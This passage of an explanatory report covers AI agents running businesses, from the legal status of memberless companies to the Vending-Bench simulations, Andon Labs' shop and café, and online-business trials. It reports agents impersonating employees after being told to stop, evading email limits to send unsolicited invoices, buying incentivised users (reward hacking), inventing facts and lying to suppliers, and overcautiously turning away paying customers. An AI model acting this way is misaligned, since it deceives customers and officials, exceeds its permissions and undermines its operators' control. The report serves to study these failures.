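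If a lamp starts a fire, the customer can sue the company. American courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer, except in some small cases. Bayern notes that an autonomous business would have to be clever enough to hire one, or it could lose by default whenever somebody sued. This would take very little intelligence if the founder put a lawyer on retainer at the start. In England, an employee can represent a company at trial with the court's permission, but an AI agent isn't an employee.

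### Bayern's company without members

Ruth has stood behind the company at every step so far. Bayern argues that she could leave it and that the agent could carry on without her. The method has four steps:

1. The founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She gives it an operating agreement, the contract that governs how the company runs, which says that the company will do whatever the software decides.
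3. She transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the company.
4. She resigns, leaving the company with no members.

The software would still not be a legal person, but it would control a company that is one, and could use the company to own property and make contracts. The company would have to obey the law like any other, and the state could ask a court to dissolve it. The software would not need to be very intelligent. Bayern's examples include a program that trades in cloud computing.

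The last step, in which the company's only member leaves, is the weakest. Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, argues that courts would not let the company continue. Under the uniform act that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, although Bayern contends that the statutes leave room for his method. He replies that lawyers once considered single-member companies a dubious loophole, and that such companies are now common.

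He also describes two ways around the problem. In one, the founder creates two companies, makes each a member of the other and then resigns from both. Each company then has a member, but no human owns either. In the other, human members remain, but the operating agreement makes it practically impossible for them to overrule the software. In a shorter article, Bayern (2019) asks how a company with no members really differs from one with thousands who can act only if they all agree.

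Bayern's method needs only one state to accept it, because American states generally govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed. A company from a permissive state could therefore do business in the others. The method is less workable abroad. A British company, for example, needs a human director, so its founder could not remove the last human in the same way.

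Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) accepts that Bayern's method works but objects to its consequences. LoPucki, also a law professor, expected companies controlled by algorithms to do best in crime and terrorism because their advantage over companies run by people would be greatest there. He thought human survival might depend on preventing such companies. Bayern defended only his reading of the law and left the benefits and dangers for another occasion.

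No court appears to have decided whether a memberless company can last. But even if Bayern is right about company law, such a company would have great difficulty opening an ordinary bank account or applying for a tax number, because it could not name a human who managed it. These identity checks are probably a bigger obstacle to Bayern's method than the rules on membership. His first article on the idea, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), relied on Bitcoin to let software do business outside the traditional financial system. A company could operate that way, but it would be unable to deal with most landlords and suppliers.

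### State laws against AI personhood

No US state treats an AI as a legal person, and legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to prohibit it. The table gives the status of the main bills, mostly from AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

| State | Status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
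| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House by 94 to 2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | In a House committee in April 2026, and not law by September |
| Missouri | Not law by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Did not become law |

The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill told HPPR for a 2026 report that he might bring back some of his ideas in a new form.

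The early laws were mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in a list of things including artificial intelligence, land, bodies of water and atmospheric gases. Tennessee's law is directly about machines and, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), excludes AI, algorithms, software and hardware from the legal meaning of "person".

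These laws change little for Ruth's shop, because the agent had no legal status to lose. AI Frontiers observes that they also leave open whether software may run a company that is itself a legal person. *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*, a forum post, says Utah and Tennessee have laws that let certain companies govern themselves through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically.

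Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would go further by banning AI systems from serving as company directors, managers or similar officers, and from owning or controlling property, including bank accounts. Anything an AI earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Ruth could presumably still use an agent to run the shop as long as she remained its manager and kept control of the account, but Bayern's company would conflict with these bans.

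Supporters of these bills mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software for harm, and some have religious reasons. AI Frontiers agrees that today's language models should probably not be legal persons, but considers permanent bans premature. It cites the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that an advanced AI with its own property could be made to pay for harm it did, which would give it a reason to obey the law. Property could also help a dangerous AI gain power, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

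### Whose profit it is

A failure at any of these steps reflects the law rather than the agent's ability, and the obstacles can change for reasons unrelated to the models. An agent that struggled to open an account in March 2026 might have managed it in June with Meow's help, without being any more capable. Testers can avoid most of these problems by having the proxy complete the formalities before the trial starts.

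With a proxy, the AI's profit legally belongs to someone else. Ruth can withdraw the lamp shop's $15,000 whenever she likes, and she owes the tax on it. Under current law, an agent can't own money, so Suleyman's test of whether an AI can make $1 million has to measure what a company earns while an agent makes its decisions.

The proxy also has good reason to interfere, since she bears the losses and may be held responsible for the agent's conduct. Ohio's bill would strengthen that reason by requiring owners to keep "proper oversight" of any AI that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare or property, and failing to do so could count as negligence. The bill would very probably cover an agent with a shop and a bank account, so a proxy in Ohio who left the agent completely alone to keep the test fair could be sued.

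## AI-run vending machines, shops and a café

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Andon Labs founders Backlund and Petersson, uses a simulation to test whether an agent can keep a very simple business going for months. The agent doesn't need a person to act on its behalf, because the bank, suppliers and customers are all software. Backlund and Petersson chose a vending machine because each task is easy, and the agent's main difficulty is repeating the tasks hundreds of times without losing track. It has to find a wholesaler, order drinks and snacks by email, set prices, collect the cash and keep the machine full.

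### The simulated vending machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It can search the real internet for suppliers, but another language model writes their replies, using facts about the real firms. To refill the machine, the agent sends written instructions to a second agent, which stands in for a human helper.

A formula determines what customers buy. For each product, a language model estimates a normal price, normal daily sales and how much sales change when the price changes. Suppose a machine normally sells 8 cans of a drink a day at $2, and every 1% rise in price cuts sales by 2%. At $2.20, a 10% rise, it would sell about 6.4 cans a day. The formula then adjusts for the weekday, the season, the weather and the range of products, and adds random variation.

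A run lasts 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the task beforehand played for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
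|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67, when the run ended |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The human did better than the table suggests, gaining $344 in 67 days, or about $5 a day. The model o3-mini gained less per day and came out ahead only because its runs lasted longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than either on average, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

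Most of the failures began on the morning of a delivery date given in a supplier's email, when the agent assumed that the goods had already arrived. It told its helper to refill the machine and received an error, because the delivery came later in the day. The models often treated this error as a catastrophe instead of checking again in the afternoon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, and when the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the model wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely accused a supplier of not delivering, demanded $30,926.50 and gave him one second to pay. In another run, o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text, which the software couldn't carry out, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

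Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the agents failed because they ran out of memory, although the agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of their own history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models, the date sales stopped was barely correlated with the date memory filled up. GPT-4o mini did worse when it had more memory. The agents' main weakness seems to have been that they misjudged their situation and didn't go back to check.

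Vending-Bench 2, the year-long successor, scores agents only on their final bank balance. Andon Labs made it harder, drawing on its experience with real vending machines. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods after agreeing a price, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. On September 23, 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,514.70, more than $4,300 ahead of Claude Opus 5. According to Andon Labs, the best models find cheap suppliers and keep working at the same rate all year, which few models managed in the original test.

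The record has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could make. Progress may well be faster, since GPT-6 Astra's lead alone equals five months of growth at that rate.

*AutoVend* (2026), which presents a rival simulation, points out that a final balance, like a real profit, doesn't show why an agent did well. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 made more money than GPT-5.5, but Petersson said on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* that this was partly due to "ruthless" tactics that GPT-5.5 did not use. Some of the gap between the two models therefore reflects their conduct rather than their commercial skill.

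### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves. They also acted as the wholesaler without the agent knowing, so the supply side was still partly simulated.

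Claudius was good at finding unusual products but bad at making money from them. When asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. But Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss.

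The agent also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one employee questioned this, the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At another point, it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer and a red tie who would deliver orders by hand. When employees objected, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

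The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. It blamed a lack of suitable tools and the model's training, which rewards being helpful even though a shopkeeper sometimes has to refuse requests.

Weeks with a loss became rare in the second phase, which used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), better tools and a supervising agent called Seymour Cash. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London. A third agent designed T-shirts, hats and stress balls, many of which made a decent profit. Even some of the metal cubes became profitable after the experimenters at Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them in-house.

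The supervisor was less impressive. It halved the number of free items, but on some nights it and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. In one business update, it reported a shortfall of $12,287.25 against a sales target, although the correct amount from its own figures was $12,350.80. It was a poor check on Claudius's judgement because, as Anthropic notes, both agents ran on the same model and so had many of the same blind spots.

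The agents were still easy to fool. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg" as a name for the supervisor, and a colleague falsely claimed that a department had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir was now chief executive. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic wrote that the agents needed a lot of human support, partly to get them out of situations like these.

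These businesses were also very small. In August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of a little over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine.

### The Wall Street Journal machine

The second phase may have gone better partly because Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for discounts. To find people who would still press it, Anthropic put a machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal and let reporters test the set-ups from both phases.

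According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), the reporters quickly manipulated the agent and found several creative ways to get its stock free. This was an unusually hard test, since Anthropic had invited them to look for weaknesses. Most customers just pay, but even a few dishonest ones could get a real shop into trouble, because one who finds a trick that works can repeat it or tell others.

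### Andon Market

By the spring of 2026, Andon Labs thought vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models, according to a launch post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and handed it to Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000 and the goal of making a profit.

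Luna designed the logo, chose the stock and hired two full-time assistants. It has access to the shop's bank account, email and security cameras, and it assigns the staff tasks on Slack. Customers pick up a corded telephone and tell Luna what they want to buy, and the bill appears on an iPad, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report carried in The Star, describes the shop as having empty windows, no sign outside, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. None of the goods had a price tag. The Shop! Association, a retail trade body, lists some of the prices customers heard by phone, including $28 for a mug and $14 for a handful of pistachios.

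Sources disagree about who decided to leave off the price tags. The founders told the Times that they did, so that customers would have to talk to Luna. But Schäfer, drawing on a report in the German magazine Der Spiegel, writes in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the idea was Luna's and that the assistants eventually ignored the instruction and labelled the goods. If the founders' account is right, the missing tags were part of the experiment's design, not a mistake by Luna.

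Luna had forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After about four months, according to Schäfer, the shop had sold 800 items for about $25,000, the AI had cost about $26,000 to run, and just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 was left.

The real loss is probably larger than the $38,000 drop in the balance. With $25,000 coming in, about $63,000 must have gone out for the balance to fall to $62,000. If the two assistants each work 40 hours a week at $25 an hour, they would cost $34,000 over seventeen weeks. Adding the AI's $26,000 token cost brings the total to $60,000. The remaining $3,000 could hardly pay for the stock, let alone four months' rent in San Francisco. The balance therefore very probably leaves out some or all of the rent, wages or token cost.

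Some of Luna's decisions were plainly bad. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, although the book was labeled $25. By September it still had no permit for an awning or a sign, and one of the assistants said a human manager would have dealt with this long before. The missing sign may matter more than the odd candles, because the shop depends on people walking in.

The shop's best idea was probably to sell other people's goods. Local artists and traders now sell tea, ceramics and children's books there on terms they negotiate with Luna. In Andon Market's post, written thirteen days after the opening, Luna mentions deals in which the shop pays a supplier only after selling the item. An agent that is bad at choosing stock risks much less money this way.

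### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on April 18, 2026, run by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona does almost everything else on a budget of just over $21,000. Mona started well by arranging the electricity and internet, advertising for staff, opening accounts with bakeries and obtaining a permit for outdoor seating, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

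Ordering went worse. Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of tinned ones, which were no use for the sandwiches on the menu. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered so late that the café had no sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". According to InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), Mona also told a barista to prepare for a 150-guest event that nobody had planned.

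PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a more serious failure. Mona, the AI running the café, wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human sooner. After the company told it to stop, it did the same thing under another employee's name.

In its first two weeks, the café drew an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day and had sales of about $5,700, or roughly $400 a day, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). Less than $5,000 of the budget remained by then, but Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs, which any new café would have.

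The café's sales later fell. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's token cost matched or exceeded the revenue. One purchase can serve several customers, so the two counts aren't quite comparable, but the fall is far too large for that to explain. At $8 each, nine purchases bring in $72, which wouldn't pay one barista for the day. With less than $5,000 in the bank, the café could not have survived until November unless the summer was very good or Andon Labs put in more money or paid some of the bills itself.

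### Why a shop is harder than the simulation

The largest difference between the simulation and the shops is the cost of staying open. The simulated vending machine's site costs $2 a day, or $730 a year, and the helper who fills the machine is unpaid. GPT-6 Astra made a profit of about $15,000 in its simulated year. Employing one assistant for 40 hours a week at $25 an hour would have used up that profit in fifteen weeks. Andon Market has two assistants, whose wages at that rate would be $2,000 a week, while its sales have averaged about $1,500 a week, so Luna could have lost money even if it had made every purchase perfectly.

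Token costs also matter more in the real businesses than in the simulation. Vending-Bench 2 charges the agent each week for the text it writes, but the best models still finish the simulated year with thousands of dollars. At Andon Market, the AI cost slightly more than the shop's revenue, not counting the cost of goods.

Demand also differs. In the simulation, the formula supplies customers every day, and an agent that stocks ordinary drinks at ordinary prices will sell them. Bad prices or a poor selection reduce sales, but the agent doesn't lose customers to rivals, except in Andon Labs' competitive version, where several agents run machines at the same location. An office machine is in a similar position to the standard simulated one, but Luna and Mona have to persuade strangers to come in and then to come back. According to Luna's post, some customers came out of curiosity about the AI,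 which would not sustain a three-year lease. The café's first seven months seem to confirm that curiosity isn't enough, though the season and strong competition among Stockholm's cafés may also have hurt it.

People in a real shop can also argue with the AI. Customers in the original Vending-Bench either bought things or didn't. The second version sensibly added dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds, but simulated suppliers are probably less inventive than reporters in a newsroom. Luna has shown some resistance. It gave a free sweatshirt to a customer who offered to make a video about the shop, but refused a television reporter who made the same offer in exchange for a candle.

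Forgotten orders occur in both settings. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the café's surplus of gloves and napkins on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona makes later purchases without that information. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Mona could have asked a barista to check the cupboard before buying more. The simulated agent that contacted the FBI had also failed to check something simple. Checking would catch many such mistakes, even though limited memory makes them more likely.

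Finally, a simulation includes only the facts its designers thought of, and the designers of a vending simulation would be unlikely to specify that eggs explode in a particular oven. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the sketch for revision.

### Steady improvement or publicity

The founders of Andon Labs see steady improvement in this record. Early agents couldn't manage a simulated machine reliably, later ones did well with real machines, and the company then moved on to a problem that is still hard for agents. KTVU quotes the founders as confident that AI models will get a lot better, and a three-year lease makes sense only if one expects that. The scores on Vending-Bench 2 and the second phase of Project Vend support their view, although in that second phase Anthropic changed the tools as well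 as the models, and the customers had become less demanding.

Critics doubt that the shops are serious businesses. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing Andon Labs, the company that started it. Andon Labs does benefit from attention. Its main business is testing models for AI developers before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has shared its results to mock Anthropic. A café that orders the wrong number of napkins and has a Hall of Shame gets more coverage than one that runs smoothly, so the company has little reason to hurry to prevent harmless mistakes.

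But wanting publicity doesn't make the figures wrong. Andon Labs shows the shop's finances on a screen inside the shop and publishes them on its website, along with Luna's instructions. The finances so far are embarrassing. The company also says that neither the shop nor the café is a commercial venture, and that it wants to find out how such agents fail before others deploy them with less supervision. The publicity itself is a bigger problem, because curious visitors probably inflated the early sales, which makes the results harder to interpret.

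Artem Yatsenko, a Ukrainian restaurateur quoted by InternetUA, blames the café's design rather than the AI's intelligence, saying that Andon Labs told it to run a café without giving it proper limits. This is a fair point about the gloves, since a simple cap on orders would have prevented the excess, and a café chain would give a new manager rules like that. It is a weaker defence of the emails in other people's names, which continued after the company had told Mona to stop.

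The programmer Simon Willison (2026) raises another objection, that the suppliers who receive emails marked "EMERGENCY" from Mona and the police officers who have to assess its sketches never agreed to take part in an experiment. He thinks a human should check any action that affects outsiders. The café could adopt his proposal and still be a useful test if the supervisor only stopped messages that would waste people's time and left business decisions to the agent. But this would cost more, and the supervisor's rejections would have to count as help to the agent.

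Another complaint is that people do the real work. Its strength depends on how often the staff corrected the agents' decisions, since any manager would hire people to make coffee and serve customers. They did this by labelling the goods in San Francisco and keeping the eggs out of the oven in Stockholm. In most of the known cases, though, they noticed a mistake only after Mona had bought the goods, so the café still paid for it. The staff probably made both businesses more pleasant to visit than the agents could have alone, but they didn't fix their finances.

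The founders are very probably right that agents have become much better at running a vending machine, but there is no sign yet that the improvement extends to a business that has to pay wages and attract strangers. The losses also don't show that Luna and Mona are worse than human managers would be, because many new shops and cafés lose money in their first months and Andon Labs has no human-run shop for comparison.

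Andon Labs could get better evidence from the shop it already has. The lease runs until 2029, which leaves time to replace Luna's model with a newer one while keeping the staff, tools and instructions the same. If sales then rose and stayed up, the founders would have a much stronger case. Andon Labs could also give a human manager the same budget for six months, to see whether Luna or the shop is causing the trouble.

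## AI agents that start their own online businesses

An agent that starts an online business avoids paying for rent and shop staff, the largest costs of the shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm. But an online business has no passers-by, so the agent has to find a way to bring people to its website. Agents had to do this with real money in three public trials in 2026. Bottleneck Labs ran two of them in the summer, and Andon Labs published the third and largest, Make Me a Million-Bench, on December 5.

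### Make Me a Million-Bench

Andon Labs had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The businesses opened on November 30, the Monday after Thanksgiving, and ran for 77 hours. According to Faisal, each business had an American bank account, a debit card, an account with the payment company Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email. The agent in charge could also start other agents and give them part of the work.

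The rules banned cold outreach, which means writing to people who haven't asked to hear from you. The agents had to sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot, deliver it within 24 hours, and make refunds easy. The deadline probably explains business names such as Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow.

Every business lost money. The losses in the table come from Andon Labs' published results for each business, and the revenue figures come from Faisal. The standard error estimates how far the average of a model's five businesses is likely to be from the average the same model would get over many more.

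| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Range of losses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 | $43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 | $76 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 | $33 |

Fable made nearly all the sales but spent too much to get customers. Its energy-code reports, which builders use for permits, brought in $316 from four orders at $79 each. That business still lost $134, so it must have spent about $450, or more than $110 per order. The funeral programme business brought in $338 from two orders but lost $503, so it had spent about $840 of its $1,000. Fable's other five sales totalled $44.

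All twelve customers arrived through Google ads. Only 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase from Fable, while Faisal says about 4% is typical for businesses run by people. Fable's eleven sales therefore came from roughly 650 clicks, which would have produced about 26 sales at the 4% rate. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil and had brought in Fable's average of $63 each, its five businesses would have lost a total of about $70 instead of $1,013.

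That calculation gives some support to Andon Labs' conclusion that the models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. However, token costs would add about $430 per business if they matched the daily average in Bottleneck Labs' trial of seven models. This estimate is rough because that trial used different models, and Astra, which did little, may have cost much less to run.

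### How the three models behaved

Andon Labs says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". It hardly traded and spent $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs also thought Astra's conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a short Chinese report. The pessimism was justified, since an agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten all three models. Astra still spent some money, and one of its businesses, Gathered Portrait, lost $254 without making a sale.

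Some of Astra's caution is hard to defend even as strategy. It interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. American law generally lets software do this, but some sites forbid automated users, so the refusal may sometimes have been right.

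Faisal writes that the trial allowed no human help, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's 21 requests for help. The agents could evidently pass some tasks to a person, so the ban presumably covered running the business rather than every formality.

Neon was the most independent of the three and the least scrupulous. It invented birth dates and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable had refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity".

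### How much of the ranking could be luck

Astra lost an average of $113 less per business than Fable. If the two models' ten results were randomly split into two groups of five, the group averages would differ by at least that much in 64 of the 252 possible splits, or about a quarter of them, so Astra's lead over Fable could easily be luck. Its $167 lead over Neon probably isn't, because only 4 of the 252 possible splits of those two models' results give a gap that large.

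If the true profit gap between Astra and Fable is $113, a tester would need about 24 businesses per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But even a reliable lead for Astra would mostly reflect how little it spent, because the trial was too short for most businesses to earn back their advertising. Astra's businesses spent $89 each, while Fable's spent about $340 and Neon's about $280.

### One app for 24 hours

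In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took over an existing app in July 2026. The app, GutCheck, is a diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome and already had 61 users. The agent had $350, its own computer and 24 hours.

*GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) gives the full instruction, which was much harsher than the one-line version Bottleneck Labs quotes in its main text. Under that instruction, this was the company's last review, and the company would close for good unless revenue and users had grown significantly by the deadline. Money left in the bank and later results would not count.

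The agent began sensibly by checking the company's cash, users and subscriptions and finding parts of the app worth improving. It decided that, with so little time, it should look for users instead, then spent most of the day failing to reach any. It could not get its posts onto Reddit or Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, and login errors kept it from advertising with Apple and Meta. It also lost three hours to a crash after failing to notice that the Chrome browser was using up the computer's memory.

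With time running out, the agent tried to buy users by ordering 50 testers from a service called TestFi, with an incentive for them to pay for the app. Bottleneck Labs calls this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Neither of the agent's virtual cards worked, and it spent three hours emailing TestFi before the company agreed to accept a bank transfer. The 24 hours ended before TestFi sent the app to anyone.

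GutCheck finished with 66 users, so the five new ones must have come from somewhere else. The agent had sent many emails, and in the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, ending at zero. A free app may attract more users, but it can't bring in the revenue the agent also had to raise.

Bottleneck Labs' title gives a loss of $447, although the agent's own money fell by only $99.50. The other $347.50 is very probably token cost, because the company added the cost of the models to the agents' spending when it totalled the losses from its next trial. The agent in the earlier trial read 320.7 million tokens, so the token cost would be just over $1 per million. That is a believable average for an agent that rereads much of the same text at every step, because developers usually charge less for text a model has recently read.

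### Seven agents for 72 hours

Bottleneck Labs published its second trial in September. Each of the seven agents had $300, a computer, a bank account, a Stripe account and an email address, and had to find its own way to make money. Bottleneck Labs reports that the agents earned nothing from outsiders and that their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20. Running the models cost about $400 per agent, more than the $300 each agent was given.

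The agents sent 2,797 emails. Grok 4.5 decided to sell rewritten CVs and collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from discussions on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One of the job seekers complained publicly of getting about three messages a day.

Qwen 3.8 offered paid checks of public software projects and sent their owners free reports as samples. When it reached its email provider's limit, it paid for a second provider and sent another 113 messages before that account was blocked too. Because Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, it then used Stripe to send strangers 50 invoices for between $49 and $599. In its recorded reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided that this was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already had a free report.

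Qwen's invoices came to $12,350. Grok used the same method to get around its own email limit and billed people for $81, bringing the total to $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it found out, so nobody knows whether any recipients would eventually have paid.

Other agents mostly waited. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair web pages that weren't winning customers, sent 20 messages and got no reply. Muse, a Meta model, slept for more than 40 hours, over half the trial. Sleeping didn't save the agent money, because Bottleneck Labs paid for the models separately, though an agent that has written to customers may have good reason to wait for answers. In July the experimenters had prevented long pauses by sending the agent "continue" at regular intervals.

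### How the rules shaped conduct

| | App trial | Seven-agent trial | Make Me a Million-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $350 | $300 per agent | $1,000 per business |
| Time | 24 hours | 72 hours | 77 hours |
| Goal | More users and revenue, or the company closes | As much money as possible | The highest profit |
| Effect of leaving money unspent | None, as it counted for nothing | Kept the balance up | Kept the loss down |
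| Cold outreach | No stated ban | No stated ban | Banned |
| Revenue from outsiders | $0 | $0 | $826 |

Many of the readers 褚 quotes blamed the instruction for what happened in July. One compared it to the rule in some firms that a department loses part of next year's budget if it doesn't spend all of this year's. The $99.50 for testers didn't count against the agent's score. In Make Me a Million-Bench, every dollar spent did count, and Astra went to the other extreme. Both agents responded fairly reasonably to what the experimenters had told them to value.

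Other readers replied that pressure doesn't excuse deception, and that the agent could have said the task was impossible. There is some evidence that the agent's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was prone to cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any other public model it had run with the same set-up on software tasks. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect that rate, so both sides may be right. But a threat of closure can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen and Grok behaved worse in the second trial, and the instruction that Bottleneck Labs quotes from that trial contains no threat.

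The ban on cold outreach probably did more good than any change of tone would have. Grok and Qwen had abused cold outreach, and the ban meant that the agents in Make Me a Million-Bench had to find customers by advertising instead. Those agents also ran on newer models, which may account for some of the improvement. The ban did nothing about Neon's birth dates, because a rule stops only the conduct that somebody thought to forbid.

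Simulations suggest that deception is a wider problem among AI agents that run businesses. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models made money from a simulated vending machine and deceived their suppliers. Opus made up past prices when bargaining, and GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for.

Training may matter as much as rules. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse in the simulation than Opus 4.6 after Anthropic removed some training in business skills and in dealing with adversaries. Andon Labs believes this training had made the earlier model more profitable and less honest. The later Opus 5 earned more than any previous model, and it lied, formed cartels and refused refunds.

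In the real trials, however, agents earned nothing from dishonesty. People can complain, and email providers can close an account. But sending a false message costs an agent almost nothing, so very few successes are enough to make the method worthwhile. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents outside any trial that write to strangers asking for $20, claim that they will be shut down without it, and sometimes pretend to be children.

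### What held the agents back

In the seven-agent trial, the main obstacle was finding customers. The agents' paid ads appeared only 76 times, and the seven businesses had 11 genuine visitors in total. If 4% of visitors buy, the chance of at least one sale from 11 visitors is about 36% (1 − 0.96¹¹). The lack of revenue is therefore almost no evidence about whether anyone wanted the products.

Faulty tools caused some of the failures. Bottleneck Labs found that its browsing software got the July agent blocked on nearly every site, and one of the two card services was broken. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench could buy Google ads, and two of the three models made at least one sale within 77 hours. Many websites try to block automated visitors, so an agent may fail because it cannot reach customers, before its commercial ability is tested.

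Once visitors arrived, judgement mattered more. Fable kept paying for clicks that cost more than they earned, and Astra turned away willing buyers. A human founder might well have made Fable's mistake in the first three days of a business, but would have been very unlikely to make Astra's.

The evidence on trust is less clear. Visitors may have distrusted a website that was only a day or two old, but Fable's prices or a poor choice of ads could explain its low conversion rate just as well. An experimenter could find out by splitting the same paid clicks evenly between a page built by the agent and one built by a person.

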